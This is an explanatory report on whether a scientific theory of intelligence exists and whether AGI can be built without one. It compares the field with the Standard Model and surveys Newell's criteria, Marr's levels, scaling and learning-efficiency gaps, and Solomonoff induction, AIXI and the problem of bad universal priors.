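# Whether we have a scientific theory of intelligence, and whether AGI can be built without one

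## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Several companies are trying to build one, mostly by training ever larger neural networks (webs of simple units whose connections the training adjusts) and seeing what they can do. Many researchers say that nobody has a scientific theory of intelligence. They say the study of intelligence, in brains or in machines, has nothing comparable to the Standard Model in physics, which lists what matter consists of and predicts the results of experiments. Some of them also believe that attempts to build AGI cannot succeed, or cannot go well, without such a theory.

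### Who makes the claim

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) makes the bluntest recent statement of the claim in *Without a theory of intelligence*, an essay published on 17 August: "we have no theory of intelligence." He lists what nobody knows about intelligence, including how to measure it and whether it is one thing or several. He also reports that a small group of scientists is trying to found a field to develop such a theory, with the Berkeley neuroscientist Jacob Yates as one of its conveners.

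A weekly seminar at Berkeley has the same purpose. The notice for its session of 2 September, Piantadosi's *One idea the science of intelligent systems needs* (2026), describes modern AI as "a new technology without scientific foundation". According to the notice, the study of brains also still lacks principles that would connect the interactions of many neurons to intelligent behaviour. On that account, engineers have no full theory of the brain to draw on.

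Herbert Roitblat (2025) writes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that there are many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it. Tomaso Poggio of MIT has spent decades looking for such theories. The Transmitter's *Tomaso Poggio on his quest for theories* introduces his search with the remark that engineering has so far outpaced theory. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) place today's AI somewhere between 1800, the year of Volta's battery, and 1864, the year of Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Between those years, people could make useful electrical devices but could not explain what unified them.

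Some of these claims may deserve discounting, because people who want to found a discipline have a reason to say that it does not exist yet. Ben Goertzel's admission in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) is harder to discount, because he had worked for decades on a theory of his own and has a reason to promote it. He grants that neither he nor anyone else has a comprehensive theory that could guide the design of AGI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), who also have principles to propose, concede much the same.

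### What the Standard Model does

To understand the comparison with physics, one needs to know what theory physicists have. CERN's *The Standard Model* outlines it. Matter is made of twelve kinds of particle: six quarks, some of which make up protons and neutrons, and six leptons, including the electron. Three forces act on them through the exchange of other particles. Photons carry electromagnetism, gluons carry the strong force that binds quarks together, and W and Z bosons carry the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. Astronomy's *What is the Standard Model of particle physics* counts 17 particles in total, including the Higgs boson, which is part of the mechanism that gives the other particles their mass.

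The theory does not predict about 19 of the constants it needs, so physicists must measure them. *Standard model physics from an algebra?* (2016) lists 13 that concern the masses of the matter particles and the way quarks of different kinds mix, two that concern the Higgs field, three that give the strengths of the forces, and one for a term in the theory of the strong force that appears to be zero. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) gives "at least 18" and omits that last term from its list. The original theory treated neutrinos as massless, but they have mass. Accounting for this adds seven constants in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) and nine in *Modelling electroweak interactions*, which includes two more phases.

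This is a theory because it predicts many results from a few measured constants. Physicists can use those constants to calculate others, such as the masses of the W and Z bosons, and when experimenters at CERN found both particles in 1983, their masses had the predicted ratio. Peter Higgs and others proposed the Higgs boson in 1964. On 4 July 2012, two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle in the expected mass range, at around 126 GeV, or about 134 times the mass of a proton. Further measurements confirmed that it was the Higgs boson. The theory required the particle to exist but did not fix its mass, which has to be measured. The prediction could still have failed. If the collider had searched the whole range of possible masses and found nothing, physicists would have had to rebuild a central part of the theory.

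The Standard Model still has large omissions. It does not include gravity or dark matter, the unseen material whose pull astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. CERN's page adds that the theory does not explain where the antimatter went after the big bang, or why matter comes in three "generations" of ever heavier particles. The science writer Philip Ball, in The New World, calls it "not so much a theory as a kind of summary" of what physicists know. He has a point about the constants, which nobody can explain. But the theory already included the Higgs boson in the 1970s, before physicists knew the particle existed, so it was more than a summary. *Standard model physics from an algebra?* seems closer to right in finding almost no fault with the theory except that it is incomplete.

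So a theory can be incomplete and still count, which makes the standard considerably easier for a theory of intelligence to meet. Such a theory could leave out consciousness, as the Standard Model leaves out gravity, and it could take some of its numbers from measurement. The critics themselves mostly use more modest comparisons. Goertzel uses aerodynamics, and Kelly uses the theory of heat, which came after the first steam engines. Proving them wrong wouldn't require a list of the basic components of thought, like the Standard Model's 17 particles.

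### Theory, empirical law and design knowledge

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "theory" for three kinds of knowledge that can exist separately. Our knowledge of the tides includes an example of each.

An explanatory theory is a small set of principles from which many separate facts about a subject follow, along with predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In Newton's theory of gravity, for example, the same rule accounts for a falling apple, the Moon's orbit and the tides.

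An empirical law is a regularity that people find by measurement and can use for prediction without deriving it from a deeper theory. At some beaches, for example, high water comes about fifty minutes later each day. Someone who records the times can discover this pattern and use it to predict next week's tides without knowing Newton's theory of gravity.

Design knowledge is what builders must know to make a device work, whether or not anyone can explain what the device makes or studies. For example, medieval millers built tide mills, in which a gate lets the rising sea into a pond that later drains past a wheel. They had to know where to dig the pond and how to hang the gate, but not why the sea rises.

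The field of AI has plenty of design knowledge. Roitblat lists what people contribute to a current model: the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, the pattern of connections, the training task, the rules for using human feedback, and about a dozen other things. On his list, the machine only adjusts its own numerical settings by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each setting in whatever direction reduces the error. He uses the list to show how much of the apparent intelligence belongs to the designers, but it also shows what they know how to do.

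AI also has empirical laws. The best known are scaling laws, which give a network's loss (how badly it predicts its data) as a function of its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a bolder claim of the same type. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, which means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, objects that equal steps make sense only on a scale with equal units, and that nobody has shown that intelligence has such a scale. The objection seems right, because anyone can compute a network's loss, but nobody can yet compute "intelligence" as Altman uses the word. Even if someone found a unit, the claim would describe how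 much intelligence the resources produce without explaining why they produce any.

Kelly overreaches when he writes that "if we have no theory, we can never predict what AI will do". The notebook on the beach is a counterexample, because people predict many things from regularities they cannot explain. But nothing in the notebook shows where its rule stops working. Some coasts have only one high tide a day, and the notebook's owner will learn this by going there, whereas someone with a theory of the tides has at least a chance of working it out at home.

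Theory does not always come after practice, either. Goertzel gives an example of each order from AI's history. Genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection, began as an analogy with biology and acquired a useful formal theory only after years of experiment. Deep neural networks had fairly useful theory early on but produced little beyond toy examples for decades, until the supporting technology caught up. These are theories of particular methods, though, and even a complete theory of how a genetic algorithm searches would not necessarily explain what makes a mind general.

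### What "general intelligence" and "AGI" mean

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" before AI researchers did. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed a single underlying dimension, g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that g typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. These findings describe how people differ from one another and don't establish that g is a part of the mind that an engineer could copy.

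In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) credits his definition with being clear, practical and fruitful for research on people, but rejects it as a universal one because its problems are most obvious when the subjects are not human. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions in 2007, and *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds that researchers in different subfields still use different and often incompatible models of intelligence. Bender (2026) objects in *Artificial Intelligence* that even the term "artificial intelligence" lacks a precise definition and covers everything from chess programs to the prediction of protein shapes.

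The 70 definitions are some evidence that there is no theory, but they don't prove it. People measured temperature with thermometers long before anyone could say what heat was, and the good definition came with the theory. Boring meant his own definition of intelligence to serve only until further observation allowed a better one.

Differences between definitions of AGI matter more, because they determine whether someone has already built it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as systems that can generate about $100 billion in profits. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) measures whether a system is adequate in all the human abilities that psychologists have catalogued, so a system that reasoned brilliantly but had no working memory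 would score badly. Roitblat requires the full range of human problem solving, including ill-structured problems, where the solver must first work out what the problem is and what would count as a solution. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has claimed AGI on the basis of recent models, and disputes the claim. Brockman and Roitblat could disagree about whether such a model is AGI even if they agreed on every fact about it.

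In this report, AGI means a machine that can learn and do about the range of intellectual tasks that people can, unless a source uses the term differently. People are the standard because, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) observes, human beings, individually and as a civilisation, are the only general intelligence available to study. With only one example, it is hard to separate what any general intelligence must have from what people merely happen to have. The paper therefore counts a property as required only if a system without it could not meet the definition. This rule is sensible, but applying it means judging which properties systems that nobody has yet seen could do without, and a theory of intelligence would help us make that judgment.

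### Two questions in one

The claim that AI lacks a theory confuses two questions, whether an explanatory theory of intelligence exists and whether building AGI requires one. The confusion goes back to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it, which puts the description before the machine. Bender remarks that calling this a conjecture spared the proposers the work of defending it.

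Most builders now start work before they have a theory. Goertzel describes the common approach as making more and more powerful systems, experimenting to see what they can do, and working out explanations afterwards as needed. Someone who works this way can accept that no theory exists and ask what difference it makes. An interviewer for the Poggio Lab asked the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas why anyone should bother with theory if scaling laws and clever engineering keep delivering better results.

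The critics differ on how much AI needs a theory of intelligence. Roitblat distinguishes the engineering challenge of finding methods that match human competence from the natural science challenge of identifying how a system achieves it. He argues that the engineering will not succeed with current approaches, because general intelligence depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Poggio and Gabrieli say only that intuition and brute force work for now and are probably unsustainable. Kelly expects AI to keep advancing with or without a theory. He says the lack of a theory of heat held steam engines back for decades, but engineers built them anyway. He wants a theory of intelligence mainly to avoid waste, for example by knowing whether an approach is any good before a $100 million training run. He also thinks there is a good chance that alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals and values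 that suit ours, will need one.

A theory of intelligence could also exist but be of no use to builders, for example if it described an ideal reasoner that no physical computer could run. Or there might be no theory to find. Kelly allows that intelligence, like life, may be too messy for any formula to capture. In that case, AGI would be possible only if it could be built without a theory.

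## What a theory of intelligence would have to explain

Even an incomplete theory of intelligence has to explain something. One attempt to say what began as a complaint about psychology.

### Newell's complaint

In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell, who worked in both AI and psychology, complained that psychologists were collecting results without joining them together. He was commenting on a symposium whose papers he admired. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied, such as the way the moon looks larger near the horizon. He added 24 either-or questions they used to explain them, including nature or nurture, and serial or parallel processing. He thought that experiments never settled these questions and that people grew tired of them and moved on.

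In one of Newell's examples, people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same moments, three others in the right. They find it easier to report all the left ones and then all the right ones than to report them in pairs. The psychologist Donald Broadbent first explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, a new article explained it by how long each item has to wait in memory. Newell was confident that the new explanation would not settle the matter either.

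He thought the trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods, so there is always another explanation to try. He argued that predicting what people will do requires knowing their goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of their mental machinery. He wanted psychologists to build models that carry out a whole task, to study one complex task such as chess in full, or to write a single program that performs many small tasks.

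Newell later drew up criteria for a theory of the whole human mind, in slightly different versions in 1980 and 1990. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, of Carnegie Mellon University, reduced them to 12, called the result the Newell Test, and used it to grade two theories, classical connectionism and ACT-R. Classical connectionism explains the mind as a neural network. ACT-R, Anderson and Lebiere's own theory, combines explicit facts and rules with numerical quantities that determine which of them come to mind.

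| Criterion | Question for the theory | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it do almost any task, with lapses like a person's? | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How well does it cope as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
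| Dynamic behaviour | Can it handle surprises in changing surroundings? | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it draw inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Language | Is it ready for a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Does it explain what awareness is for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it learn in all the ways people do? | Better | Better |
| Development | Does it account for how abilities grow in childhood? | Better | Worse |
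| Evolution | Does it bear on evolution and other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? | Best | Worse |

These grades compare each theory's performance in one area with its own performance in the others. Each theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", because Anderson and Lebiere thought it improper to grade their own theory against a rival. We therefore can't use the table to judge which theory is better, or whether either is any good, but it does show where two very different theories were both weak, most of all on evolution.

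A larger problem with using Newell's list to judge theories is that most of its criteria describe what a system can do, and builders can now meet several of them without a theory. A large language model (a network trained mainly to predict text) uses language and draws on vast knowledge, but having a working model is not the same as having a theory of how it does this. The criteria are better read as a list of facts to explain, which leaves open what would count as explaining them.

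### What is computed, how, and in what

The vision scientist David Marr argued in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that we need to understand the nervous system at four "nearly independent" levels. The later, better-known version has three: the problem the system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and the hardware it runs on (the level of implementation).

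Addition shows the difference between the levels. Two people can get the same sum by different procedures, one by carrying digits and the other by counting on their fingers. The hardware can also differ. Ganguli (2026) points out in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that a digital computer adds using circuits of many transistors, whereas a neuron adds its incoming voltages directly, because voltages naturally add. Someone could know everything about the transistors without knowing that the neuron also does addition.

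It is easier to find out what a system computes than how. Marr (1982) discusses an experiment in which people decided whether two drawings showed the same object rotated or its mirror image. Their response time increased linearly with the angle between the objects, which suggests that people mentally rotate something. Marr called this interpretation controversial and valued the experiment mainly for making psychologists take mental representations seriously. Newell, commenting on similar work, doubted that anything in the head rotates continuously, because the visual system seems to take samples. He also noticed that in one set of results the relationship was linear only when the experimenters averaged over different starting positions.

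For artificial networks, the top level looks easier still. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting from the training objective, which we know because people chose it, and reasoning from it to the system's behaviour. It compares this to understanding bird flight partly through the aerodynamic principles that any bird must obey. This is a good place to start, but "predict the next word" describes little of what a language model ends up able to do, and many different procedures would reduce its prediction errors.

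Brains and machines have different hardware, so a theory that covers both can't be mainly about hardware. It would have to identify the problem they have in common and what their solutions share. A theory of the brain alone could explain the hardware in more detail, but it wouldn't cover machines.

### Minimum, measure and limits

Kelly's essay has a different list of questions, closer to what an engineer would want answered. He asks how to measure intelligence, whether it is one thing or several, what is the smallest thing that can produce it, and how far it can go. He wants to know, for example, whether today's language models achieve 1 per cent or 90 per cent of what is physically possible on their chips. A theory might also include how much energy and how many bits of data each unit of learning requires.

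Physicists can already answer a simple version of that last question. Ganguli describes work on molecular sensors, such as those a cell uses to detect chemicals, that derives the smallest error a sensor can achieve with a given amount of energy. Greater accuracy requires more energy, and the calculation also gives the structure of the best sensors. Nobody has a comparable result for anything that reasons, but it is clear what one would look like.

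What counts as the smallest intelligent thing depends partly on what we mean by "intelligent". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes a Santa Fe Institute workshop where the speakers disagreed about this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described intelligence as the ability to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", and used insect larvae as examples of competence without comprehension. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call a system intelligent for solving problems in one narrow domain. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) uses the word more broadly still, and attributes a bare minimum of intelligence to physical systems that reduce disorder locally. No experiment will show which of these three uses is correct, though a successful theory might make one of them much more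 useful than the others.

### Learning from little data

The best-known number a theory of intelligence would have to explain is the amount of text a machine needs. Ganguli estimates that a large language model needs about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the roughly 100 million a person needs. Someone reading about eight hours a day would take some 240,000 years to read ten trillion words.

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of 13. AI developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifteen trillion tokens would be nearly 160,000 times the child's total, or about 120,000 times if a token averages three-quarters of a word.

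However, the model and the child have learned different things. The model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in many languages, which no 13-year-old can do, and it must have needed some of the extra text to learn this. The comparison also leaves out everything the child sees and touches. Ganguli grants this but doubts that it explains enough, because it is hard to see how watching more scenes would have taken humanity from Newton to Einstein in about ten generations.

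He puts more weight on how children learn. They experiment and choose what to attend to, and adults arrange their lessons in a sensible order. A child taught only by hearing random sentences from the internet and being told the next word would learn very little. Children also start with a brain whose basic plan evolved over some 500 million years. All of these probably contribute, and a theory would have to explain how much, for instance by predicting how many fewer words a network would need if its training text were put in a sensible order.

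*Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* (Huang, 2024) treats intelligence as, to some extent, the ability to generalise from a few examples. The paper also points out that many modern networks do well on new examples even though they have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. Traditional statistical theory implied that such networks would fit the training examples and do badly on anything new. A theory of intelligence would have to explain why machines generalise better than the older theory allowed but still worse than children.

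### Energy

Ganguli gives the power consumption of a brain as 20 watts (Kelly says 25) and that of training a large language model as tens of megawatts, about a million times as much. But total energy use also depends on time, and a brain takes years to educate. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. A training run drawing 20 megawatts for three months would use about 43 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 12,000 times as much. People can also copy a trained model, whereas every child has to learn from scratch.

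Ganguli attributes much of the gap to digital computing. The laws of thermodynamics require energy for every fast and reliable switch, and a digital computer makes all its switches fast and reliable. In the brain, signals take milliseconds and connections often fail, but the final result is good enough for survival. If he is right, much of the gap comes from hardware, and a theory of intelligence would not need to explain that part. It would still have to explain how the brain thinks reliably when its connections often fail.

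### New tasks, other species and scale

People can learn to control air traffic or program computers, although they did not evolve to do either. Anderson and Lebiere counted this flexibility among the most distinctive features of human beings. Artificial networks learn new tasks less reliably. When a network learns a second task, it often loses the ability to do the first, because the new training overwrites the connections that the first task depended on. One remedy is to estimate how much each connection matters to the old task and limit changes to the important ones. Huang notes that this helps, but that nobody has a principled account of how to prevent the forgetting.

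Large language models can do a wide range of tasks from instructions alone, although most of their training consisted of predicting text. A theory should let us predict which training will help with which task, whereas people now mostly find out by trying.

Differences between species pose a similar problem. At the Santa Fe workshop, the psychologist Alison Gopnik reported that species with longer childhoods tend to be more intelligent as adults, and argued that a long childhood gives an animal time to explore before it has to provide for itself. Her argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain what a human brain does with that time that a chimpanzee's brain does not. The human frontal cortex is greatly enlarged, but it is somewhat enlarged in other primates too, so the difference might be one of degree.

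The effects of scale are the best measured, thanks to scaling laws. Ganguli says that a theoretical explanation of the scaling laws for data has appeared only recently for language models. A theory of intelligence would have to connect the fall in loss that scaling laws describe to the tasks the network becomes able to do, which are what people care about. Huang reports that some abilities seem to arrive in leaps as models grow, and compares this to water freezing or boiling.

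### Why easy things are hard

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. In 2021 Millhouse and colleagues found this asymmetry "surprisingly resilient", despite considerable progress in both areas.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that we misjudge difficulty because we notice only the thinking that takes effort. Getting a joke feels easier than doing calculus, so we assume it requires less intelligence. This explains why people were surprised, but not why one task was harder for machines than the other, and it gives no way to predict how hard the next task will be for them.

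Machines also make different mistakes from people. Ganguli gives the example that changes to a picture too slight for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel it. Classifiers will also confidently identify a cat or a dog in what looks to people like random noise. The tasks that machines fail at change as the machines improve, so a theory that explained only today's failures would soon be out of date. A theory of intelligence would have to let us derive a system's strengths and weaknesses from how it works and what it learned from.

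### Which demands are essential

Some of these requirements go beyond what the Standard Model achieves in physics. Huang's eight challenges include subjective experience, and Newell's list includes consciousness. A theory could leave both out, along with the history of how intelligence evolved, much as the Standard Model leaves its three generations of matter particles unexplained. It could also take the steepness of a scaling law from measurement rather than derive it. Kelly's limits would be valuable, but they are like the limits thermodynamics sets for engines, and not covering engines isn't a flaw in the Standard Model.

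A theory of intelligence doesn't have to predict every detail of behaviour. It might not explain why people remember the last words of a list best, just as respected theories in other fields leave some details unexplained. Ganguli cites the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that explaining how large-scale properties emerge from many simple parts is as fundamental a problem as finding the parts. Physicists had to develop new tools to explain why metals conduct or why glass is both rigid and fragile.

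A theory of intelligence must also explain generalisation and transfer, because they are what make an intelligence general. It must explain how performance depends on data and scale, since otherwise we couldn't use it to distinguish a system that will succeed from a smaller one that won't. It must predict something measurable, such as scores on particular tasks, but it doesn't need a single unit of intelligence. Its predictions must also be falsifiable. Hochberg's theory, which divides intelligence into solving problems and planning routes to a goal, is meant to apply to everything from physical systems to AI, but he concedes that it is not yet readily testable.

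It is harder to decide whether one theory must cover both brains and machines. Huang thinks a unified framework for neural computation may be impossible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued at Santa Fe that it is a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", apart from the goals and limitations of a particular kind of agent. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity and on watching where other people look. She added that it would be hasty to dismiss such traits as human quirks, because any general intelligence might need something like them. If general intelligence does not need them, there could be one good theory of human intelligence and another of artificial networks. The second would matter more to anyone trying to build AGI, provided it covered machines nobody had built yet.

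### A test

In a test that would cover most of the essential demands on a theory of intelligence, a theorist would be given a description of an unfamiliar system and a new task, and would predict the system's score before anyone measured it. For a machine, the description would include the network's design, its training data, its training objective and the computing power its builders used. For an animal, it would include the structure of the brain and the animal's upbringing. Either description should also include the system's goal, since Newell was right that behaviour is hard to predict without knowing it.

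We would compare the theorist's predictions with those of someone who only extrapolates, by drawing a line through the scores of the most similar systems. The extrapolations will often be nearly right, because people's scores on different mental tests are correlated and networks follow scaling laws. To do better, the theorist would need smaller errors across many systems and tasks that a third party had picked beforehand. Some should be cases where extrapolation fails, such as a task on which a small network beats a large one.

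A theory of intelligence would have to do more than predict results better than a trend line, because a statistical program fitted to thousands of old results might also do that without explaining them. The theory's predictions would have to follow from a few principles stated in advance. If they failed to beat the line, the principles could still be right and the calculation too difficult. It would be sensible to begin with small networks and simple animals, where people can do the calculations.

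Researchers have passed modest versions of this test. In 1969 Donald Dansereau modelled how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. His model needed half a dozen or more quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number into memory. He measured each one in a separate small experiment instead of fitting it to his results, then used the model to predict how long the multiplication would take. Anderson and Lebiere later reported that undergraduates were using ACT-R to predict people's absolute response times, also without fitting. In both cases, though, the modellers had first written down the steps a person would take to do the task. With an unfamiliar system, the theorist would have to work out those steps as well.

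## Mathematical theories of ideal intelligence

Some theorists avoid having to work out a system's steps by asking what a perfect system would do. They define the best possible learner, prove theorems about it, and treat brains and machines as approximations to it. The most developed theory of this kind grew out of the problem of predicting the next item in a sequence.

### Solomonoff induction

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Nearly everyone expects 10 next. But for k = 1 to 5, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so we can't choose between them from the data alone. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a habit that philosophers call Occam's razor.

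In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop, turned this preference into mathematics. His theory needs a measure of simplicity, and the usual one is Kolmogorov complexity, K. The K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer print it. A trillion zeros have a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than that will print them. The chosen computer, called the reference machine, has to be universal, meaning that it can run any other computer's programs with a suitable translator program.

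Solomonoff's predictor starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the surviving programs that lead to each possibility. If the even-number rule took 10 bits and the longer formula took 25, the odds in favour of 10 over 58 would be 2¹⁵ to 1, or 32,768 to 1. The predictor still keeps the longer formula, and if the next number turned out to be 58, it would discard the even-number rule.

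Li and Teng (2026) restate a guarantee for this method in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If the data come from any process that a computer can simulate, including a random one, the predictor's expected squared errors, added up over an endless sequence, never exceed a fixed multiple of the K of that process. The predictor needs no prior knowledge of the subject, and its predictions converge on the true probabilities. The choice of reference machine hardly matters here, because changing it adds at most the length of a translator to any K, which raises the limit on the errors by at most a fixed amount.

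This result is somewhat relevant to real networks. If people train a network to predict sequences from many sources, and the training works perfectly, the network will behave like a weighted mixture of those sources. That would partly explain how a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, since the examples shift the weights towards the sources that fit them.

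Real training is never perfect, so Li and Teng analyzed predictors whose loss is slightly above the ideal. Averaged over all the sources, the extra error is about as small as the gap in loss. For a single source of complexity K, however, it can reach roughly the gap multiplied by 2ᴷ. With a gap of 0.01 bits and a K of 30, that is about 10.7 million bits. They suggest that this helps explain why models with high average scores can fail badly in unusual situations. But this is a worst case, and we can't use it to predict which unusual situations a particular network will fail in, or whether another network with the same loss will fail there too.

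### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent, called AIXI, that chooses actions as well as making predictions. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. To choose an action, it considers every program that could be producing its experience, discards those that contradict what has happened so far, and weights the rest by their length as before. It then considers every way it could act for the rest of its lifetime, averages the total reward that the remaining programs would give for each, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. It repeats this process after seeing the result.

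Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why an agent has to look ahead. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. On the turn after climbing, it slides down and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that cares only about its next reward will rest for ever, whereas AIXI will climb once it has worked out how the slide behaves.

Hutter (2012) says in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that universal artificial intelligence appears to be the first "sound and complete" mathematical theory of rational intelligence. By "complete" he means that the definition leaves no gaps to fill in later, not that he has derived every feature of intelligence from it. He expects creativity and logical reasoning to emerge from the pursuit of reward, but says most such claims remain unproved. He expects any model of human intelligence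 to be messy, and restricts his theory to ideal rational behaviour.

He compares the theory to superstring theory, as the most promising candidate for unifying its field. The comparison may be less favorable than he intended, because no experiment has confirmed a distinctive prediction of string theory, as experiments have for the Standard Model.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define a measure of intelligence. They started from a sentence that condenses many of the definitions they had collected: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version, which they call universal intelligence, is

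Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, K is the complexity of the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments count most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, since it can do nothing except in chess, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

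Suppose there were only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0.0008, or about 0.238. Agent B scores 0.125 + 0.0563 + 0.0070, or about 0.188. A is therefore more intelligent. B does better in two of the three environments, but A scores higher overall because it excels in the simplest one.

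On another reference machine, the first environment could take 4 bits to describe and the second 2. A's score would then fall to 0.107 and B's would rise to 0.263, making B the more intelligent agent, even though neither the agents nor their rewards have changed.

Changing the machine alters K by at most the length of the translator, but this can still change an environment's weight greatly because K is in the exponent. A difference of two bits multiplies or divides the weight by four, and a 100-bit translator could change it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

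### Bad universal priors

The weights are also AIXI's initial beliefs, or its "prior", so a bad reference machine affects what AIXI does as well as how we score it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much harm this can do. In one construction, they start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives it any reward again once the agent deviates. Finally, they build a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

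An AIXI with this prior never learns that the threat is empty, because the punishing environment and the normal one look identical as long as it obeys. In one version, the agent is always 99 per cent confident that deviating means disaster, and it keeps to the policy unless it expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward from doing so. If the policy is to predict only every third bit correctly, this AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

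A bad prior can do lasting harm to an agent that acts, because the agent learns only about what it tries. A passive predictor sees the next symbol whatever it expected, so it eventually corrects a bad prior. Leike and Hutter show that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum possible universal intelligence on a different reference machine, and that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a suitably chosen one. An earlier result in AIXI's favour was that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but they prove that this is true of every agent. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging on the best actions.

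Hutter is thus a co-author of the best-known objection to his own theory. But Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The 2015 proofs also use contrived machines that nobody would choose by accident. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that everyone could agree on one reference machine, after which the choice matters little.

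Nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One idea is to require short translators in both directions between a candidate and some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. The requirement might not even exclude the bad machines, since Leike and Hutter's figures imply that both translators can be fairly short when the enforced policy is simple. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all universal machines instead of picking one, and finds that this yields the same class of predictors as before, though someone must still choose how to weight the machines.

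Switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, so choosing one by convention is not as harmless as choosing between feet and metres. The agreement proposed in 2026 also concerns prediction, where the choice of machine did the least harm.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp does this, and over time its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, on any reference machine. However, it has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter.

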